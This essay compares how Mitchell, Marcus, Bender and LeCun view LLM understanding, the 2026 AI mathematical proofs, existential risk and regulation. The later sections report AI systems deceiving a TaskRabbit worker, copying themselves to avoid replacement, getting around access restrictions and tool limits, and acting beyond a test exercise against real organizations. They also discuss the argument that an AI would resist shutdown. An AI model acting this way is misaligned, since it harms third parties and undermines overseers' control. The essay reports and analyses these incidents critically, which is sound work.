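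Bender's warning about the label "AI" is reasonable, since AlphaFold's success is little evidence that a chatbot gives good legal advice. The warning is less convincing when applied to LLMs, because a single LLM now translates, writes software and proves theorems, which does not fit well with her description of AI systems as separate and "purpose-built".

Mitchell shares some of Bender's worries about how people react to fluent text, but she treats understanding as something to investigate by experiment. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Steven Strogatz asked her what would count as evidence of understanding. She mentioned a philosopher who distinguishes 25 kinds, and doubted that there was a single "real" kind. She suggested that deep understanding might mean understanding something in many different ways. She said a chatbot can write a coherent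 short story and then fail oddly when asked about it. She also hopes that research on the inner workings of models will show what they can and cannot do. Evidence of the kind Beckmann and Queloz collect could therefore change her mind, but probably not Bender's.

### LeCun: learning from more than text

LeCun objects that text contains too little information about the world. He gave a rough calculation on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. A large LLM of the time had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second. By that estimate, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through sight, some 50 times as much data as the LLM.

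LeCun thinks that people learn to predict the results of their actions mostly by watching and acting, long before they can read, and that text leaves out much of what they learn. He therefore wants machines to build world models from video and other sensory data. In his preferred method, the training program hides part of a video and the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part rather than every pixel, because details such as the flutter of leaves are unpredictable and rarely matter. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen.

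This is promising evidence for the method, but moving objects around a table is far from human-level intelligence. The calculation is also weaker than it looks, because one frame of a video is nearly identical to the next, while writers mostly record what they think is worth saying. People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, though LeCun could reply that touch and movement also provide a great deal of data. But LLMs seem to learn partial world models from text, as Beckmann and Queloz argue in their account of how models keep track of facts and changes. Tracking facts falls well short of predicting how a stack of plates will topple, but it makes the "never" in Browning and LeCun's remark about systems trained on language alone harder to defend.

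Mitchell agrees that machines need world models. In her March 2026 interview with Riley, she agreed with LeCun that human intelligence is less general than it seems, and added that much of its generality comes from living among other people. But she holds that a world model must also support analogy. A machine might predict perfectly how a bridge will bear a load without understanding what it means to "bridge" a gender gap. She is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient.

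| | What LLMs lack | Proposed remedy | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Humanlike abstraction and analogy | No fixed design; better experiments on what models can do | Models that use a concept reliably in unfamiliar problems |
| Marcus | Rules that apply to any value | Neural networks combined with symbolic tools | A network that follows rules reliably without such tools |
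| Bender | The link between words and what speakers mean | None; she objects to the pursuit of a general learning machine | A system that learned this link from text alone |
| LeCun | Predictive models of the world | Training on video and other sensory data | A text-trained system that plans well in new physical situations |

The last column is an inference from their arguments.

### Four accounts of the 2026 proofs

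The mathematical results of 2026 are a hard case for all four critics. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, as Quanta Magazine reported, about 10,000 of the company's AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Computers have checked the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from explicit rules.

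Marcus has the most to explain, because exact rules matter most in mathematics. If he is right, an LLM working alone should go wrong in a long, original proof, while one with symbolic tools might succeed. He interprets the Riemann result this way. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics. Few other fields have anything comparable, so he doubts that the success will extend to them. In 2024, he had predicted that methods based on checkable answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere.

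His reading fits the Riemann proof better than it fits the other results. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026), his own post on the Erdős result, quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought the real technical news was how little extra machinery the model had needed. It had mostly reasoned at length in words. According to OpenAI's description of the Navier–Stokes case, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached their answer after about 88 hours, and putting it into Lean took another 17. So Lean seems to have confirmed an argument the agents had already found.

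Symbolic tools may still have played a larger part than this suggests, since the agents may have used them along the way or the model may have trained on problems that Lean could check. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell. He wrote that the system behind the October manuscripts might be a real step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic training data. Until OpenAI says more, the strong claim that networks cannot follow rules reliably looks doubtful, but the weaker claim that they benefit from symbolic checking looks right.

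Neither LeCun nor Bender seems to have commented publicly on these proofs, so what follows about them is inference. LeCun has less to explain than Marcus, because mathematics is written down and a proof requires no knowledge of how physical objects behave. The results also help his side of the argument with Marcus, since they suggest that networks can learn to manipulate symbols very well. But he can no longer easily say that systems trained mainly on text are bad at long chains of reasoning. To defend his view, he would have to rely on its claims about the physical world.

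Bender's argument does not predict failure here. Lean checks whether one line of symbols follows from another, and the check does not depend on what the symbols mean. Formal proof may thus be where a system with access only to form should do best. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, come close to this view when they say that OpenAI has separated "solving" from "understanding" and produced "dead logical artifacts". But they mean understanding by mathematicians, who in their view make a theorem part of mathematics by reading, criticizing and using it.

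Scott Aaronson is more impressed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes of the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's October papers and expects mathematicians to do new things with those ideas once they understand them. If he is right, the proofs contain more than correct strings of symbols. Bender could still say that readers supply the meaning, but we would then learn little from her argument about what such systems can do.

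The proofs are harder to reconcile with Mitchell's account than with Bender's. Mitchell expects a system without humanlike abstraction to fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems, and nobody had solved these problems before. The Erdős result also combined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried, which sounds like analogy as she defines it. In the Quanta interview, recorded in July before the later proofs, she called the combination creative, but said it was hard to know what "transfer" means for a model that has trained on practically everything in mathematics.

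That answer is partly fair, but it could be used to dismiss almost any success. The ingredients of a proof may be in the training data even when the combination is not, and finding new combinations of known ideas is much of what human mathematicians do. Her other point is stronger. There is an old saying in AI that hard things are easy for machines and easy things are hard, and she compared the mathematics to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but led to little outside chess. Marcus makes the same comparison. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. Still, her picture of jagged intelligence allows for brilliant proofs alongside strange mistakes.

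Mitchell also asked how the model reached the answer. She recalled an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined hundreds of mathematical ideas, produced mostly junk, and left a person to pick out the interesting results. To tell whether today's systems work by insight or by a much larger search, she wants to know how many wrong paths they took and how they recognized the right one. OpenAI has said its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. It would help to know how many of those went into dead ends.

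## Existential risk and regulation: where the four agree and part

None of the four expects AI to wipe out humanity soon, but some of their reasons contradict each other. They also disagree about existential risk more broadly (human extinction or any equally permanent catastrophe) and about what governments should do.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and warned of mass disinformation, lost jobs and machines that might outsmart and replace people.

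Marcus signed the letter and told Reuters that it was imperfect but right in spirit, because people needed time to understand the consequences of the technology. LeCun did not sign, and wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with its premise.

Mitchell did not sign the letter either. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), she agreed that researchers should make existing systems more accurate and transparent, but she thought the letter mixed sensible requests with "breathless hype". It presented as fact that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The evidence was a paper by researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, about a version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not test.

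Mitchell "most resonated with" the response from Bender and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper. They argued that describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machine. They wanted laws that would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' output.

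The same week, US Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Mitchell replied that every sentence of the tweet was incorrect. Murphy accused his critics of trying to bully politicians away from regulating AI, which she found ironic, since she strongly favors making tech companies more transparent and accountable. Marcus used the same tweet as a cautionary example in an essay urging people to stop treating AI models like people, according to The Conversation's *Evolution is making us treat AI like a human*. He and Mitchell had much the same complaint about exaggeration, but she feared that signing the letter would add to it, while he thought slowing down was worth accepting an imperfect text.

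### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued together in a public debate in Toronto against the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Their opponents were Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarized the positions of Bengio, Tegmark, LeCun and Mitchell. He sides with Bengio and Tegmark, so Mitchell and LeCun may not always agree with his wording. By his account, LeCun thought that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, was possible in the foreseeable future. He expected people to keep it under control and thought it no more likely than an asteroid to destroy humanity. Mitchell did not expect superintelligence in the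 foreseeable future, and called the fear of it ungrounded speculation that drew attention away from current harms. Tegmark put the risk at more than 10 percent, and Bengio thought superhuman AI might be five to 20 years away.

Mitchell's and LeCun's arguments are hard to reconcile. His depends on engineers choosing a machine's goals, but she argued in 2019 that nobody could easily insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. If she is right, his safeguard may not work. Her reassurance about timing, in turn, fails if he is right that superintelligence may be coming.

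The two sides were also partly answering different questions. LeCun said engineers would make AI safe, which assumes they will do the work that Bengio and Tegmark were asking for. A bridge that is safe because inspectors check it every year still needs those inspections. Mitchell, in complaining about distraction, assumed that the risk was very small, which was the point in dispute. Nobody set a time limit, though even a danger 50 years away would be a threat.

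Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent supported it, according to the organizer's final tally, which a commenter copied under von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a win for Mitchell and LeCun. But the voting system failed, so the audience voted later by email, and it is unclear how many did. The three-point shift is therefore weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

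### Can a machine be superintelligent and lack common sense?

Mitchell had set out her main argument four years earlier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his book *Human Compatible*, worried about machines that pursue the wrong objective. One of his examples was a superintelligent climate system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of people. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

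1. In people, general intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, social judgment and a sense of self.
2. The same is probably true of any generally intelligent machine.
3. Such a machine would therefore develop its goals by living in human society. Engineers could not simply insert them.
4. Its common sense and values would restrain the way it pursued those goals.

If all this is true, Russell's climate system could not exist, because a machine with the general intelligence to outwit humanity would also have the judgment not to kill everyone to meet a carbon target. Mitchell wrote that she could not prove this.

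The usual reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A machine might understand what people want and still pursue something else, just as con artists often understand their victims very well. Mitchell answered Bostrom in a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, writing that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports separating intelligence from goals in this way.

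That answer is weaker than it sounds, because psychology and neuroscience mostly study humans and other animals, whose minds evolved, and LLMs came about very differently. Mitchell's own first rule for testing machines is to watch for the tendency to see human qualities in them, and it is risky to assume that an intelligent machine must have humanlike values.

Even if the orthogonality thesis is right that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one. People who worry about extinction therefore add a second claim, that a machine with almost any goal will try to survive and gain resources, because both help it succeed. Geoffrey Hinton makes this argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Mitchell replies there that a person you ask for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the world's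 resources.

Russell also argues that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. Mitchell is right that people don't behave this way, but people who fetch coffee also care about their friends, their free time and staying out of prison. Her example shows that an agent with ordinary human concerns is fairly safe, but Russell was asking whether a machine would have those concerns.

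Mitchell's own work on jagged intelligence raises a bigger problem for her argument. A jagged system might become extremely good at breaking into computers without having much common sense. Such a system could do great damage, but her argument would not cover it because it would not be generally intelligent in her sense. She partly accepted this in an interview summarized in Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*. She expected truly intelligent AI to pick up ethics as it was "socialized", but agreed that systems which reach their goals in dangerously creative ways could be a serious risk.

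In 2019 Mitchell also thought general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". People can still argue about what counts as general, but after the progress of 2026 it would be unwise to rely on that forecast as a reason to discount existential risk.

### Marcus, Bender and LeCun on extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answered that people need not worry about that scenario. He does not think machines are trying to take over the world or will try to soon, although he expects them to become superintelligent eventually. Even if they did try, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they could kill every last person, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated answer. He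 considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt but finds it unconvincing on this point. In his view, people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about war.

This is a good objection to confident predictions about 2030. It is weaker against existential risk in general, because people could permanently lose control of their future without all dying, and the danger would not end in 2030. Marcus himself describes the growing concentration of power in AI companies as highly dangerous.

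Marcus blames "Doomers" for part of that concentration. Each time they warn that AI will kill everyone, he says, investors give the companies billions more. This claim is hard to test because investors were also responding to products that people were buying. But Marcus thinks at least some people at the companies believe the warnings and aren't just using them as a sales trick. He cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus is alarmed that people who believe this keep building AI.

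Bender is more suspicious of talk of extinction, which she thinks diverts attention from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and using people's writing without permission. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna treat predictions of doom and paradise as closely related, because both present the technology to the public as enormously powerful.

But a claim can help sell a product and still be true. It also matters that Bengio has no chatbot to sell and that Coxon had left the industry when he spoke to Cooper. Governments can protect workers now and also prepare for greater dangers later. Bender's point about responsibility is stronger. When people say that "the AI" did something, it is easy to forget that a company decided what the system could access and whether anyone was watching.

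In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that AI will have no such drive unless people build it in. LeCun wants machines that plan their actions to satisfy objectives engineers have written, including limits the machines may not cross. At the Munk Debate, he also said that good people would have better AI than bad people.

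Companies do not choose everything their models learn to do, as Anthropic's recent reports show. LeCun can reply that this is a fault of LLMs and one of his reasons for wanting a different design. But his engineers would still have to write objectives that include everything important, and Russell's climate example is about how easily engineers can fail to do that. LeCun's claim about good people's AI also depends on defense being at least as easy as attack.

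### "Scheming" and real websites

Mitchell objects to words such as "scheming" because they suggest that a chatbot has motives. Her last column for Science, in July 2025, was about why chatbots misbehave, and she announced it in *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*. She later told Quanta Magazine that such systems may be "just role-playing".

The Quanta article gives two examples of how stories about AI scheming can become exaggerated. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described how GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to have poor eyesight. The transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card, though GPT-4 did invent the eyesight story. Hinton has described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Researchers had told that chatbot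 to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had supplied an email explaining how it might copy itself.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on scheming. It compares this research with attempts from the 1960s onward to teach language to apes such as Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs. The ape researchers often relied on anecdotes and were too quick to see human abilities in the animals. Mitchell uses the story of Clever Hans in a similar way.

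These criticisms apply best to staged tests. Anthropic has since reported four kinds of incidents on real systems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

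In a more serious incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

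Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this and three earlier incidents partly on the company's own poor security. It also named two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The second is, on a small scale, what Russell feared from the climate system. This shows that a very capable system can lack the restraint that Mitchell expected to come with intelligence, though it doesn't show that Claude wants to survive or to rule anyone. She could fairly answer that Claude's abilities are uneven and that it is not generally intelligent, but then her argument offers little reassurance about the systems people are using now.

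METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of catastrophic risk that October. Its best guess was that the risk from the models' misalignment had been low as of July, mainly because their capabilities were limited. This supports the critics who think disaster is not imminent. But Mitchell argues that a machine closer to general intelligence should have more of the judgment that makes it safe, whereas greater capability would remove METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low.

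AI can do harm without humanlike intent, just as a virus can kill millions of people without planning to. Mitchell accepts this much, and told Quanta that if people let AI systems loose with access to their bank accounts, the results could be "catastrophic" even if the systems were only playing a role.

Whether "scheming" is the right word still matters, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt resembles a thriller, researchers should write better tests and companies should be careful about prompts. If it pursues the same aim across many ordinary tasks, its training has a deeper flaw. Mitchell's methods could help researchers distinguish the two cases by removing the dramatic instructions, varying the task, and checking whether the behavior persists.

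### What they want from governments

In 2023 Mitchell asked for more openness about how companies train and test their models, for evaluation by independent researchers, and for public funding of research into how models work. In her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, as part of an argument about metaphors, she discusses the view, held by the psychologist Alison Gopnik among others, that AI is a "cultural and social technology" like writing, libraries, markets or bureaucracy. All of these let people use knowledge that others have gathered, and all changed society gradually.

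Mitchell thinks the choice of metaphor affects the law. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, a defense that would not work if AI were seen as a library. If lawmakers see AI as a tool, they may regulate its uses as they regulate medical devices or cars. If they see it as an agent that might go rogue, they may limit the computing power companies can use for training, or demand strong evidence that a model will not deceive people.

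The library comparison works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but less well for a system that acts on the internet by itself and can do things a library can't, such as get around paywalls. The two approaches to regulation may also be closer than she suggests. Makers of high-risk medical devices already have to show that their products are safe before selling them, which is similar to asking AI companies for evidence about deception.

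Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do, and that a new agency should monitor them afterwards and be able to recall them. His proposal goes further than Mitchell's 2023 requests. Bender wants the disclosure and liability rules she and her co-authors described in their reply to the pause letter, along with protection for workers.

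LeCun is the outlier. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was counterproductive, and he prefers rules for particular uses. He also wants companies to publish their models openly, so that a few firms do not control the technology. Meta, his employer at the time, was releasing its models that way, so he had an interest in the policy. But openness does help Mitchell's kind of research, because outsiders can study a published model even after its maker has moved on to another. The drawback is that a company can't recall a model that anyone can download.

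The four also argue differently. Mitchell tends to pick a specific claim and ask what evidence supports it. She will also debate people who disagree with her, as she did with Russell on a Munk Debates podcast in 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). She can be blunt. She wished she had worded her tweet to Murphy more politely, and von Wendt thought she was arrogantly dismissive of Bengio and Hinton at the 2023 debate. Marcus names the companies and people he thinks are wrong, and now criticizes the "Doomers" behind the pause letter he signed. Bender often uses ridicule, and her targets include journalists and researchers who adopt the industry's language. LeCun's most prominent opponents on extinction are Bengio and Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award.
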